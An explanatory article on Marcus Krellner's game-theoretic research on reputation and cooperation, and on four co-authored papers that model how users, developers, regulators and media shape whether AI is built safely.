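# Marcus Krellner's game-theoretic models of trust, media and AI regulation

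## Krellner's research on reputation and the methods behind the AI models

Marcus Krellner is an evolutionary game theorist who studies how reputation sustains cooperation. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread in a population when players copy those who earn more. Between 2024 and 2026, Krellner co-wrote four papers that apply this approach to AI governance. The players are AI users, developers, regulators who may or may not enforce safety rules and, in two of the papers, the media. Krellner and his colleagues examine when developers keep building safe systems even though all players act in their own interests.

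Teesside University in north-east England awarded Krellner a doctorate on 16 February 2024 for the thesis *Indirect Reciprocity with Private Assessments* (2024). One of the three supervisors was The Anh Han, whose group at Teesside is central to the AI work. In March 2025, *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) listed Krellner at the School of Mathematics and Statistics of the University of St Andrews. Six months later, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) listed him in Biological and Environmental Sciences at the University of Stirling.

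It is unconfirmed whether Krellner now works at Stirling. He shares an affiliation line with Theodor Cimpeanu in both papers, but Stirling's record of the journal version, Balabanova and colleagues (2026), lists only Cimpeanu and Simon Powers as Stirling people. The September paper acknowledges the grant for EcoKnowGames, a research project whose team page lists Cimpeanu but not Krellner. Krellner may have moved to Stirling, or a co-author may have updated the shared line for both of them.

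### How one misjudgement spreads

Suppose Anna drives Ben to hospital. Ben cannot return the favour, but Carla has seen it, thinks well of Anna and later lends her money. This is indirect reciprocity, a form of cooperation in which people help those with a good reputation, even strangers. Theorists usually model it as a donation game. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c, and each player's payoff is the number that results from everyone's choices. Everybody gains if everybody donates, but each donor would save c by refusing.

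Refusals to help are hard to judge. If every refusal counts as bad, people who refuse to help cheats lose their own good reputation. Researchers once thought justified punishment solved this problem. Under that rule, refusing to help someone harms your reputation only if that person is good. The rule works while the whole population shares one opinion of each member. Krellner's research concerns private assessment, in which each person judges others from their own observations, so opinions of the same person can differ.

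If Carla mistakenly believes that Anna refused to help Ben, she will think Anna is bad, while Dan, who saw correctly, will think Anna is good. When Anna next needs help, Carla will refuse and believe she is right to do so. Dan will then think Carla is bad for refusing to help a good person, but anyone who made the same mistake about Anna will not. People now disagree about Carla too, and whoever refuses to help her will divide observers again. Krellner and Han (2023) explain in *We both think you did wrong* that a single disagreement can spread in this way without any further error, until all opinions are unfavourable or close to random. People with a clean record then lose help, and the reward for helping shrinks.

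In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) examined every rule that specifies whether to help people one considers good, whether to help people one considers bad, and how to judge a donor afterwards, given the act and one's current opinion of both donor and recipient. After they removed duplicates that only swap the labels "good" and "bad", 258 rules remained. For each rule, they checked whether a lone newcomer with any other rule could earn more than the residents following it.

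When there were no errors, 15 cooperative rules resisted every newcomer from all three starting levels of reputation tested, as did 38 rules that lead to defection. Under all 15 cooperative rules, a good person who helps keeps a good reputation, whoever receives the help. All 15 also assign a bad reputation to at least some people who refuse to help a good person, though four of the rules do so only if the refuser already had a bad reputation. Four of the 15 were stable whenever the benefit of helping exceeded its cost. Seven needed a benefit at least twice the cost, because a habitual defector has a good reputation half of the time under these rules and so receives half of the possible help.

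With errors, none of the 15 rules remained stable. The only stable rule was to refuse to help anyone. Misjudgements made cooperators help each other less, which lowered their earnings and allowed newcomers to invade.

That is a severe test. Cooperation can survive even if a rule fails it, because a rule can lose to one rival and still be common over the long run. *The Last One Standing?*, a 2022 conference paper, reported that recent work had made indirect reciprocity under private assessment look feasible after all.

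### Three repairs

Krellner and Han's best-known remedy is "pleasing", in which a donor acts on what other people think of the recipient instead of their own view. In the example, Carla would ask around, find that most people like Anna, and help her, so Dan would have nothing to disapprove of. Krellner and Han introduced the idea in *Putting oneself in everybody's shoes* (2020) and developed it in *Pleasing Enhances Indirect Reciprocity-Based Cooperation Under Private Assessment* (2022). Pleasing raised cooperation for most of the strategies they studied, even when the donor consulted only a few others and doing so lowered the donor's payoff. In the longer article, they also found that even without pleasing, some of the "leading eight", a set of strategies known for succeeding when reputation is public, kept cooperation well above a baseline. Pleasing requires donors to have some way to learn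 what others think, which the error-prone judges in the original problem lacked.

Another line of work looked at agreement itself. Let r be the share of opinions that are good, and a the chance that two random people hold the same opinion of a third. Earlier models treated opinions as independent, which gives a = r² + (1 − r)². With r = 0.6 that comes to 0.52, hardly better than a coin toss. But the same 60% could also describe a population in which everybody likes 60% of the members and nobody likes the rest, and then agreement is complete. Krellner and Han cover the ground between with a number d that runs from 0 (good opinions scattered evenly) to 1 (a perfect split). Rearranged, their formula is

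a = 1 − 2r(1 − r)(1 − d²)

so that r = 0.6 and d = 0.5 give an agreement of 0.64.

They simulated 171 distinct strategies in populations of 100 and found that some moral rules lead to high agreement even though everyone judges independently. If observers approve of help regardless of who receives it, one kind act leaves nearly all of them with the same opinion of the helper, even if they disagreed about the recipient. More agreement does not always help, though, because it can lower reputations as well as raise them, and cooperation rises and falls with reputation.

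The latest proposal, *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025), adds promises to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before playing, each may promise to cooperate, and the promise binds only if both make it. Onlookers judge only what happens under a joint promise. Of the nine strategies, one that involves promising only to trusted people and cooperating only under a promise became highly prevalent and brought high levels of cooperation.

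This is because an onlooker's opinion of your partner no longer affects their judgement of you. If onlookers misread one act in ten, each promise-keeper is well regarded by about 90% of the population and each promise-breaker by about 10%, and these errors do not lead to further ones. However, the model assumes that everyone knows, without error, which pairs have promised, so it again relies on shared public knowledge, now about promises rather than people.

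The conditional player, who cooperates only on a good signal, carries over to the AI papers, but pleasing and joint promises do not. Reputation also works in only one direction there. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues point out that nobody monitors the users in their model, who adopt safe AI purely because it benefits them.

### Replicator dynamics and imitation

The AI papers rely on two standard methods for working out where a population ends up.

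Replicator dynamics are equations for very large populations in which a strategy grows when it earns more than average. Let x be the share of players who use strategy A, and let P and Q be the average payoffs of A and its only rival, B. The population average is xP + (1 − x)Q. The share of A changes at a rate equal to x times A's lead over that average, which simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P − Q)

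The population rests where the right-hand side is zero, which happens when everybody plays B, when everybody plays A, or at a mix where both earn the same. A resting point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Small disturbances die out if the slope of the right-hand side with respect to x is negative at that point, and grow if it is positive. When several populations evolve together, a matrix of slopes (the Jacobian) replaces the single slope, and the resting point is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts.

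In a small example, help has a benefit of 3 for the recipient and a cost of 1 for the helper. Helpers assist everyone except people they recognise as defectors, whom they identify 80% of the time. Defectors never help. In each pair, both players get one chance to help the other. A helper then earns 2 with another helper and loses 0.2 on average with a defector, for an average payoff of 2x − 0.2(1 − x), where x is the share of helpers. A defector earns 0.6x on average. Helpers therefore earn 1.6x − 0.2 more than defectors, a difference that is zero at x = 0.125.

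| Share of helpers | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | stable |
| 0.125 | +0.175 | unstable |
| 1 | −1.4 | stable |

The game has two stable outcomes, general defection and general helping, and the initial share of helpers determines which one a population reaches. Starting with 10% helpers leads to defection, and starting with 15% leads to helping.

(The equation that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues print has an additional factor of 1 − x. With two strategies this only slows the change down. With the four user strategies in their model it rescales each strategy differently, so if their simulations used the printed form, some of the paths could differ from those of the textbook equation.)

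Finite populations need a different treatment, because chance matters in them. Here a randomly chosen player looks at another and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

where D is how much more the other player earns and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss, and at very large β players copy only those who do better. With β = 1, the usual value in the September 2025 paper, a player who is 1.4 behind copies with probability 0.80, and a player who is 1.4 ahead still makes the mistake of copying with probability 0.20. Now and then a player also tries a strategy at random, which modellers call a mutation.

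If mutations are rare, the whole population plays a single strategy nearly all of the time. Occasionally a lone mutant's strategy takes over, which moves the population to another uniform state. The long-run share of time in each state depends on how likely these takeovers are. With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the ratio of time at "all A" to time at "all B" is e^(βS), where S is A's payoff lead over B summed over every possible mix, from a single A-player to a single B-player. In the example above, S is 4 for ten players who don't play against themselves. At β = 1 the ratio is then about 55 to 1, so the population spends about 98% of the time in the state where everybody helps. With more than two uniform states, one puts the takeover probabilities into a transition matrix and computes the shares of time from it.

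Replicator dynamics give two stable outcomes, and the finite method almost rules one of them out. That result depends on numbers the modeller chooses. Reducing β to 0.1 lowers the 98% to 60%, even with every payoff unchanged. A high frequency of safe development in these calculations is therefore a share of time under an assumed strength of imitation, not a forecast of how many companies will behave well.

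### From AI races to four papers

Han had been applying these tools to AI for some years. In 2019, Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts proposed a research agenda for modelling the "AI bidding war". *To Regulate or Not* (2020) modelled an idealised race in which teams either take safety precautions or skip them to get ahead. Later papers looked at races between unequal competitors, at voluntary safety commitments and at incentives for auditors. One result from this series is that over-regulation can keep valuable AI from being adopted at all. The newer papers add users, whose decision to adopt or refuse AI gives developers and regulators a reason to care about their own reputations.

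The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, gave Han a small grant to organise an "AI Governance Modelling Workshop", according to the acknowledgements in the September 2025 paper. The institute had already supported Perret and Han during work on *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*. Both media papers have the same 18 authors, which would be consistent with the papers having started at the workshop, but the acknowledgements don't give its date or list its results.

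Krellner's place among the authors varies:

- *Trust AI Regulation?*, by Alalawi and colleagues, models users, developers and regulators. Krellner is eighth, in a nearly alphabetical list.
- Balabanova and colleagues add the media as a fourth group of players. Krellner is twelfth of 18, again in alphabetical order.
- *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, by Buscemi and colleagues, has language models play the roles. Krellner comes in the middle, after the first ten names.
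- Correia da Fonseca and colleagues take the regulator away and leave the media to do the work. Krellner is last of 18, directly after Han.

Alphabetical author order does not show who did the work, but Krellner's last place on the September paper may be informative. Most names are in roughly alphabetical order, followed by Han and Krellner, and in many sciences the last place goes to whoever supervised the project. The paper is also the closest of the four to Krellner's own subject, as it deals with reputation, noisy judgement and how players use a signal they cannot fully trust. However, the corresponding author is Henrique Correia da Fonseca, and the paper has no statement of who contributed what. It is reasonable to guess that Krellner had a leading part in this paper, but there is no comparable evidence for the other three.

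Krellner does not appear to have made any public statement on AI in his own name. The only evidence of his views on it is in his joint papers, whose claims are attributable to all the co-authors.

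## When users, developers and regulators settle on safe AI

The first of the four joint papers, *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), has three groups of players and no media. Its model allows for regulators who don't enforce the rules. Enforcement takes work, such as auditing code and training data, and regulators save money by skipping it. This is a particular worry if governments delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which have a profit motive.

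Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user adopts or refuses the AI system, the developer builds it safely or unsafely, and the regulator enforces the rules or does nothing. Their payoffs depend on nine parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the finite-population calculations |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | user's benefit from safe AI | 4 |
| ε | risk factor: share of that benefit a user gets from unsafe AI | varied |
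| b_P | developer's income from an adopted system | 4 |
| c_P | extra cost of building safely | 0.5 |
| u | fine for an unsafe developer | 1.5 |
| b_R | regulator's income from an adopted system | 4 |
| c_R | cost of enforcement | 0.5 or 5 |
| v | regulator's cost of punishing an offender | 0.5 |
| b_fo | regulator's reward for catching an offender | varied |

With ε = 0.5, unsafe AI is half as useful as safe AI. With ε = −0.5, it does harm equal to half the benefit of safe AI. In the baseline version there is no reward, and the payoffs when the user adopts are these:

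| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| safe | idle | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| unsafe | enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| unsafe | idle | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

If the user refuses, nobody has any income. A safe developer still loses c_P, and an enforcing regulator still loses c_R.

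### Why enforcement collapses

Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce. Each group's incentive is the payoff lead of one choice over the other:

- adopting over refusing: b_U(y + ε(1 − y))
- safe over unsafe: uxz − c_P
- enforcing over staying idle: −c_R − x(1 − y)v

The regulators' expression is always negative, because they collect b_R from every adopted system whether or not they enforce, and enforcement costs them money. They therefore stop enforcing, so z falls to zero and developers no longer face a fine. Unsafe development is then cheaper by c_P, so every developer chooses it. A user who adopts an unsafe system earns εb_U, so all users adopt if ε is positive and all refuse if it is negative. These are the only stable states of the baseline.

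A bigger fine does not help, because nobody is left to impose it.

### Rewards for catching offenders

Suppose a government pays regulators b_fo for each unsafe developer they catch whose system a user has adopted. The lead of enforcing over staying idle becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

If all users adopt and all developers are unsafe, regulators gain from enforcement when b_fo exceeds v + c_R, the combined cost of punishing and regulating. But the reward shrinks as offenders become rarer. When every developer is safe, an enforcing regulator again loses c_R and gets no reward, so enforcement lapses and unsafe development returns.

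One set of simulations in the preprint uses c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and b_fo − v = 1.5. With these values, if all users adopt, developers are indifferent between being safe and unsafe when 1.5z = 0.5, which means a third of regulators enforce. Regulators are indifferent between enforcing and not enforcing when 1.5(1 − y) = 0.5, which means two thirds of developers are safe. The population cycles around that point. When many developers are unsafe, more regulators enforce, and more developers become safe in response. Regulators then have less reason to enforce, and as enforcement falls, more developers become unsafe again.

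Alalawi and colleagues call this a stable limit cycle, meaning a loop that draws in nearby paths. When all users adopt, the equations give a weaker result, in which the population follows a closed loop from any starting point, and that point determines the loop's width. On every loop, an average of two thirds of developers are safe and a third of regulators enforce.

On average, the share of safe developers is y = 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v), and the share of regulators who enforce is z = c_P/u. Doubling the fine, u, therefore halves the share of regulators who enforce but doesn't change the share of safe developers. To get more safety, a government has to raise the reward. At b_fo − v = 5, 90% of developers are safe on average, though no finite reward brings that share to 100%.

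When unsafe AI harms users (ε < 0), general refusal, with unsafe developers and idle regulators, is always stable because nobody earns a reward if nobody adopts. A large population that starts with enough trust can still keep cycling instead. In the worked case, users in a cycle meet safe developers two thirds of the time, so their average payoff from adopting is 2/3 + ε/3, which is positive for any ε above −2.

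For negative ε, the preprint also classifies universal trust and safety without any enforcement as stable, provided the fine exceeds the cost of safety. The paper's own equations contradict this. With no regulator enforcing, nobody pays the fine, and a developer who switches to unsafe AI saves c_P. The slope that determines stability is +c_P, or +0.5 here, so the state is unstable. The preprint classifies the state as unstable for positive ε, and the developers' slope does not depend on ε. Two smaller errors concern the mixed state in all three groups. Its formula leaves out c_R in the regulators' share, and its condition should require b_fo to be above v, not below it.

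None of this affects the two main conclusions, which are the same in the abstracts of the preprint and the journal version of *Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2025). Rewards lead to some safe development and trust if the technology is not too risky. Users who judge their regulators bring about more of both, if enforcement is not too expensive.

### Users who look at the regulator first

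In the third version, regulators have a public reputation. A user with conditional trust adopts if the regulator enforces and refuses otherwise. An idle regulator now loses the income from adoption, and the three leads become

- conditional trust over refusing: b_U z(y + ε(1 − y))
- safe over unsafe: uxz − c_P
- enforcing over staying idle: b_R x − c_R + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

The new term b_R x does not vanish when all developers are safe, which is where rewards failed. The preprint omits the stability analysis for this version on the grounds that it resembles the previous one, but the result is quite different. At full trust, safety and enforcement (x = y = z = 1), the Jacobian's eigenvalues are −b_U, c_P − u and c_R − b_R. All three are negative if

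u > c_P and b_R > c_R

For the safe state to be stable, the fine has to exceed the cost of safety, and the regulator's income from adoption has to exceed the cost of enforcement. Neither condition depends on ε or the reward. With b_R = 4 and c_R = 0.5, the eigenvalues are −4, −1 and −3.5, so the safe state is stable. With c_R = 5, the last eigenvalue becomes +1, so the state is unstable and regulators give up enforcement.

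Even when the safe outcome is stable, a large population may never reach it. If all regulators are idle, conditional users adopt nothing and earn the same as refusers, so selection doesn't make them more common. When developers are unsafe, a regulator gains by starting to enforce only if more than c_R/(b_R + b_fo − v) of users are conditional, which is one in seven with cheap enforcement and no reward. Developers earn more by being safe only if the share of conditional users times the share of enforcing regulators, xz, exceeds c_P/u, or one third. Shares of 60% each give 0.36, which is just enough, but shares of 50% each give only 0.25.

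Small populations can reach safe AI by chance. Alalawi and colleagues also ran the finite method, with 100 players in each group, a selection strength of 0.1 and rare mutations. While regulators are idle, refusal and conditional trust have the same payoff, so conditional trust sometimes takes over by chance. A single enforcing regulator then gets a payoff 3 higher than its idle peers, even without a reward, and safe developers spread after that. In the fully safe state, a lone unsafe developer has only about one chance in 209,000 of taking over, whereas a lone safe developer among unsafe ones has about one chance in ten when regulators enforce and users trust them.

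The results depend heavily on the cost of enforcement:

| Cost of enforcement | Unsafe AI | Without conditional trust | With conditional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | still useful (ε > 0) | users always adopt; developers are unsafe at low rewards, and sometimes safe at higher ones | trust, safety and enforcement |
| 0.5 | harmful (ε < 0) | no adoption | trust, safety and enforcement |
| 5 | still useful (ε > 0) | users adopt even unsafe AI | less adoption; some safety and enforcement at high rewards |
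| 5 | harmful (ε < 0) | no adoption | no adoption |

Conditional trust makes users worse off when enforcement is expensive and unsafe AI is useful. With ε = 0.5, a user who adopts unsafe AI earns 2, while a conditional user who waits for a regulator that never enforces earns nothing. The users themselves refuse AI in this case, since regulators in the game have no power to restrict access to it, although Alalawi and colleagues describe the result that way. However, conditional trust lowers the reward needed to start enforcement against unsafe developers, from above 5.5 to above 1.5, because regulators also gain the income from adoption. At c_R = 5, enforcement still loses money once all developers are safe, so the familiar cycle follows.

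In the paper's calculations, lasting safety requires conditional users, and so does trust in AI that could do harm. But when AI is useful and enforcement is cheap, rewards alone make developers act safely part of the time. In the worked case, with b_fo = 2, both the finite method and the replicator equations put this at about two thirds. Balabanova and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they later summarise the paper as finding that effective regulation and safe development "required" conditional trust.

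### The advice to governments

Alalawi and colleagues conclude that policy should mainly make enforcement cheaper and help users tell which regulators are effective. Evaluating large AI systems takes computing hardware and scarce experts, and public bodies and universities have to compete with the developers for both. The paper therefore recommends that governments build their own capacity to assess such systems, as Britain did with its AI Safety Institute, and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective. To make regulators' reputations reliable, it proposes a register that links each AI system to its evaluations. Evaluators could also publish their experimental plans in advance, which would show whether they had really looked for dangerous capabilities.

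These proposals fit the model well because they lower c_R or improve the signal on which conditional trust depends. The paper also suggests monitoring large training runs and coordinating internationally, but the game models neither. One of its main lessons, that regulators must be good at identifying offenders, goes beyond the calculations, which assume that an enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer. The lesson would follow if regulators caught only a share q of offenders. The expected fine would then be qu, and developers would benefit from safety only if q exceeded c_P/u, which is one third here.

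### What conditional trust takes for granted

Given Krellner's earlier research, the most striking assumption is that everyone knows, without effort or error, whether a regulator enforces regulations. In that research, all 15 cooperative rules for the donation game failed when players judged each other privately and errors occurred.

A simple calculation suggests that errors do less damage here. Suppose each user misreads a regulator with probability e, independently of other users. In the safe state, an enforcing regulator then keeps a share 1 − e of its adopters, while an idle one gains a share e from users who mistakenly think it enforces. A regulator earns more by enforcing if b_R(1 − 2e) exceeds c_R. With an income b_R of 4 and a cost c_R of 0.5, users could be wrong up to 44% of the time. With a cost of 3, the limit is 12.5%. A mistake about one player does not distort users' judgement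 of another, because they judge a regulator only by whether it enforces. It would do so if users thought worse of a regulator for fining a company they wrongly believed was safe.

The source of the regulator's income matters more. Conditional trust works because the regulator receives b_R only when users adopt. A public agency with a fixed budget receives the same money either way, so its incentive returns to the baseline, where enforcement only lowers its payoff. The result therefore fits auditors funded by fees better than it fits most ministries. Alalawi and colleagues mention requiring AI companies to pay for regulatory services, but developers in their game cannot choose a lenient auditor or move to another country. They list both choices as topics for later work.

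The third version also limits users to conditional trust or refusal, so nobody can adopt without checking first. (The same holds for one of the two versions that language models later played in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025).) If unconditional adopters were allowed, they would do as well as conditional users once all developers were safe and all regulators enforced, and better if checking lowered a user's payoff at all. Regulators would keep enforcing only while the share of conditional users stayed above c_R/b_R. When c_R is low, that threshold is one user in eight, so a minority of conditional users would be enough, but nothing in the payoffs would keep that minority from shrinking.

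### When checking has a price

A 2026 follow-up from Han's group studies this problem directly as a repeated game between a user and a developer, with ten rounds in the main calculations. Trust means that the user checks the developer less often. The model reduces regulators to a fixed penalty for unsafe development.

Users have five strategies. They can always adopt, never adopt, or check every round and stop adopting after unsafe behaviour. The other two strategies reduce checking to a probability of one in four per round, either after three safe rounds in a row or after three unsafe ones. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, a trusting user, who cuts back after safe behaviour, makes 4.75 checks on average, compared with ten for a user who checks every round.

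In large populations, widely adopted safe AI is stable if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. Users in that state have stopped checking, since checking a reliably safe developer wastes money. Discerning users sustain the safe state in the one-shot game, but here the penalty sustains it and their vigilance mainly affects whether the population reaches it. The alternatives are unsafe AI that everybody adopts, which is stable if it still benefits users and the penalty is too small, and unsafe AI that nobody adopts, which is stable whenever it harms users.

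Checks by users can still make up for a weak penalty if they cost little. In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, a safety cost of 0.5 and unsafe AI that harmed users, low-cost checks led all developers to build safe AI. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When each check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers then exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

Safety was more robust when players learned by trial and error instead of imitation. In this method, called Q-learning, each player keeps a running estimate of what every strategy earns and usually picks the best, but occasionally tries one at random. The share of safe developers fell as the cost of checking rose, and reached zero at a cost of 2. With ten times as many random tries, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost, because experimentation kept some players checking after it had stopped benefiting them.

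## Whether the media can make developers build safe AI

Conditional trust depends on a source of information. In the three-player model, users know whether a regulator enforces the rules, though few people could find this out for themselves. In a paper published online in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2026, Balabanova and colleagues add journalists and commentators who inform users and are as self-interested as the other players.

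### When honest reporting pays

An outlet in this model either investigates or guesses. Investigating costs c_I and always leads to a correct recommendation. Guessing costs nothing but leads to a wrong recommendation with probability p_w. The outlet gains b_I in reputation when a user follows a correct recommendation and loses c_w when a user follows a wrong one.

With a user who follows it, an investigating outlet earns b_I − c_I, and a guessing one earns (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w c_w on average. Investigation therefore pays if

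c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w)

The right-hand side is the chance that a guess is wrong times the reputation at stake, which is the sum of b_I and c_w because an outlet that gets it wrong both misses the reward and takes the penalty. If only some users follow the media, their share multiplies the right-hand side. (The preprint's text at one point describes p_w as the chance that a guess is correct. Its payoff tables use the definition given here, and at 0.5, the value in the calculations, the two coincide.)

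When p_w is 0.5, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if b_I and c_w add up to more than 1, and one that costs 5 is worthwhile if they add up to more than 10. An outlet with b_I = 5 and c_w = 1 stands to lose 3 on average by guessing, so it would investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. In finite populations with the higher cost, honest reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when both b_I and c_w were low.

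Balabanova and colleagues conclude that developers and regulators, as well as AI systems, should be more transparent. This fits the model, since openness makes investigation cheaper. However, the model assumes that readers eventually learn which recommendations were right. They would soon find out if a chatbot gives absurd answers, but they might never find out about a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused.

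### Watching developers or watching regulators

The paper compares media that report on developers with media that report on regulators. Users either follow the media's recommendation or refuse to use AI. Both versions have a stable state in which the media are honest, users follow them and developers build safe AI, though developers do so for different reasons in each.

| | Media watch developers | Media watch regulators |
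|---|---|---|
| Users adopt if | the developer is safe | the regulator enforces |
| Media investigate if | c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w) | c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w) |
| Developers stay safe if | b_P > c_P | u > c_P |
| Regulators | stay idle | enforce if b_R > c_R |
| Net loss to a developer who turns unsafe | 3.5 | 1 |

When media watch developers, an unsafe developer loses its customers, and with them an income b_P of 4, to save a safety cost c_P of 0.5. Regulators have nobody to catch, so enforcement only costs them money. This is soft regulation: pressure from lost reputation and lost users, without legal penalties. (The paper's list of stable states misidentifies this one as having unsafe developers and enforcing regulators, but its table of eigenvalues is correct.)

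The media can make developers build safe AI even if some outlets are dishonest. If all users follow the media and outlets that don't investigate guess correctly half of the time, developers gain by building safe AI once the share of investigating outlets exceeds c_P/b_P, or one in eight.

When media watch regulators, they provide the information that the three-player model assumes is available, and that model's two conditions for lasting safety apply again. A developer that becomes unsafe then keeps its customers and pays only the fine of 1.5. Media reports on developers therefore give them a stronger incentive to stay safe, and don't depend on a working regulator.

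Neither version guarantees that developers end up building safe AI. If unsafe AI harms its users (ε < 0), there is always a stable state in which users refuse AI, developers build unsafe AI and media outlets guess. It is stable however much reputation is at stake, because an outlet without followers gains nothing from being right.

The safe state also depends on the assumption that lazy outlets guess wrong half of the time even when every developer is safe. In reality, a lazy outlet could call every product safe and be wrong only as often as developers were unsafe. If investigating costs 0.5 and 6 is at stake, it would no longer be worthwhile once fewer than about 8% of developers were unsafe, and honest reporting would then decline.

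### Users who can stop reading

The same problem arises among users in the second model, which Correia da Fonseca and colleagues presented at an artificial-life conference in Kyoto in October 2025. This model has no regulators, and the media are fixed. One kind of outlet is accurate with probability q and passes its cost c_i on to the user. The other is free and gives random advice. Users may also ignore the media and adopt everything or nothing.

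Adoption brings a developer b_c, and safety costs it c_c. A user gains b_u (here 0.4) from a safe product and loses c_u (here 0.8) from an unsafe one. If accurate media cost 0.05 and are right 90% of the time, the average payoffs to users are these:

| User's choice | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| always adopt | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| follow random media | 0.2 | −0.4 |
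| follow accurate media | 0.31 | −0.13 |

Only the followers of accurate media treat safe and unsafe developers differently. A safe developer sells to a share q of them, an unsafe one to a share 1 − q. If g is the share of users who follow accurate media, safety raises a developer's income by (2q − 1)b_c g and costs c_c, so it pays only if

g > c_c / ((2q − 1)b_c)

For b_c = 0.4 and a safety cost of c_c = 0.2, the required share of careful readers is 0.2/0.32, or 62.5% of users. Halving the safety cost lowers the required share to about 31%. If the cost exceeds 0.32, building safe AI is not the more profitable choice for developers, even if every user is a careful reader.

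A user's best choice depends on the share y of developers who are safe. On average, users earn 1.2y − 0.8 from blind adoption and 0.44y − 0.13 from following accurate media. Following accurate media beats refusal once y exceeds 30%, and blind adoption is better than both once y exceeds 88%. Following random media is never the best choice, because its payoff is always halfway between those of refusal and blind adoption.

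### Vigilance, complacency and renewed cheating

These thresholds produce a cycle. While between 30% and 88% of developers are safe, users do best by paying for accurate media, so more of them do. Once more than 62.5% of users follow such media, developers gain by becoming safe. When more than 88% of developers are safe, users can stop paying for media and adopt every product. The share of users following accurate media then falls below 62.5%, and developers again gain by making unsafe products. As these products become more common, accurate media become worth paying for again.

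Over a full cycle, an average of 62.5% of users follow accurate media and 88% of developers build safe AI. The average share of safe developers depends only on the users' payoffs and the accuracy of the media, so cheaper or more accurate media raise it. Cheaper safety doesn't raise it, but lowers the number of users who need to follow accurate media.

The payoffs also limit what the media can charge. If accurate media cost more than (2q − 1)b_u c_u/(b_u + c_u), about 0.21 here, either refusal or blind adoption always gives users a higher payoff than following the media. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report cooperation at costs of up to about 0.35, but under the textbook replicator equations, users would eventually abandon media that expensive. The limited length of the simulations or the extra factor in the printed equations could explain the higher figure.

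Some populations never enter the cycle. In one pair of runs, the four user strategies started with equal shares, so only a quarter of users followed accurate media and developers at first gained by building unsafe AI. Users who followed accurate media had to become common before the share of safe developers fell below 30%, because below that level users do better by refusing AI. This happened when 50% of developers were safe at the start, and the cycle followed, but when only 45% were safe, the population ended with unsafe development and no adoption.

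That collapsed state is stable whenever safety adds to a developer's costs, since a user who adopted alone would find only unsafe products. Full cooperation, where developers build safe AI and users adopt everything, is never stable, because a developer who switches to unsafe AI keeps all its customers and saves the extra cost of safety, c_c.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the replicator equations from 1,172,286 starting states, with c_c and c_i both at 0.1, and 38.6% ended in the collapsed state. Average cooperation across all starting states was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

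The reported average of 0.54 gives equal weight to the share of safe developers and the rate at which users adopt, so a population scores 0.5 if every developer is unsafe and every user blindly adopts. It also combines populations that cycle with populations that collapse. With these parameters, cooperation in the cycle should average about 0.87, and 61.4% of that is 0.53, so the reported figure is close to what we would expect if collapsed populations contributed almost nothing. The calculation counts every mixture of strategies as equally likely, so 38.6% is not the probability that a real industry collapses.

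Finite populations did better. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, all of whom started out refusing AI or building it unsafely, the population consistently escaped and reached high levels of cooperation. The first safe developers and the first users to pay for accurate media appeared through random experimentation. Weak penalties for experimenting also helped. Among unsafe developers, a user who pays for accurate media earns only 0.13 less than one who refuses AI. At the simulations' selection strength of 1, a refuser who compares payoffs with that user still copies them with probability 0.47. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report similar results under stronger selection, which suggests that the escape does not depend on near-random copying alone. It does require developers who keep trying safe development while it loses them money.

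### Biased media and conflicting reports

The paper's abstract calls media a "powerful soft regulator", but the model's accurate outlet is unusually good. It has no bias and is wrong equally often about safe and unsafe developers. The model also assumes that each user follows only one source.

The authors propose adding bias by having an outlet start out trusting or distrusting every developer and change its mind only if an investigation uncovers the truth. Suppose investigations succeed 80% of the time. A trusting outlet then recommends every safe developer and 20% of unsafe ones, while a distrustful outlet recommends 80% of safe developers and no unsafe ones. In both cases, safety raises a developer's chance of a recommendation by 80 percentage points, as in the original model with q = 0.9. A uniform bias in either direction therefore doesn't change developers' incentives.

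Whether an outlet is distrustful or trusting does affect when users want it. With the payoffs above, a distrustful outlet is the best choice while 16% to 85% of developers are safe, and a trusting one is the best choice while 37.5% to 92% are. Distrustful media would therefore help a population recover from widespread cheating, while trusting media would keep their readers for longer once most developers were safe.

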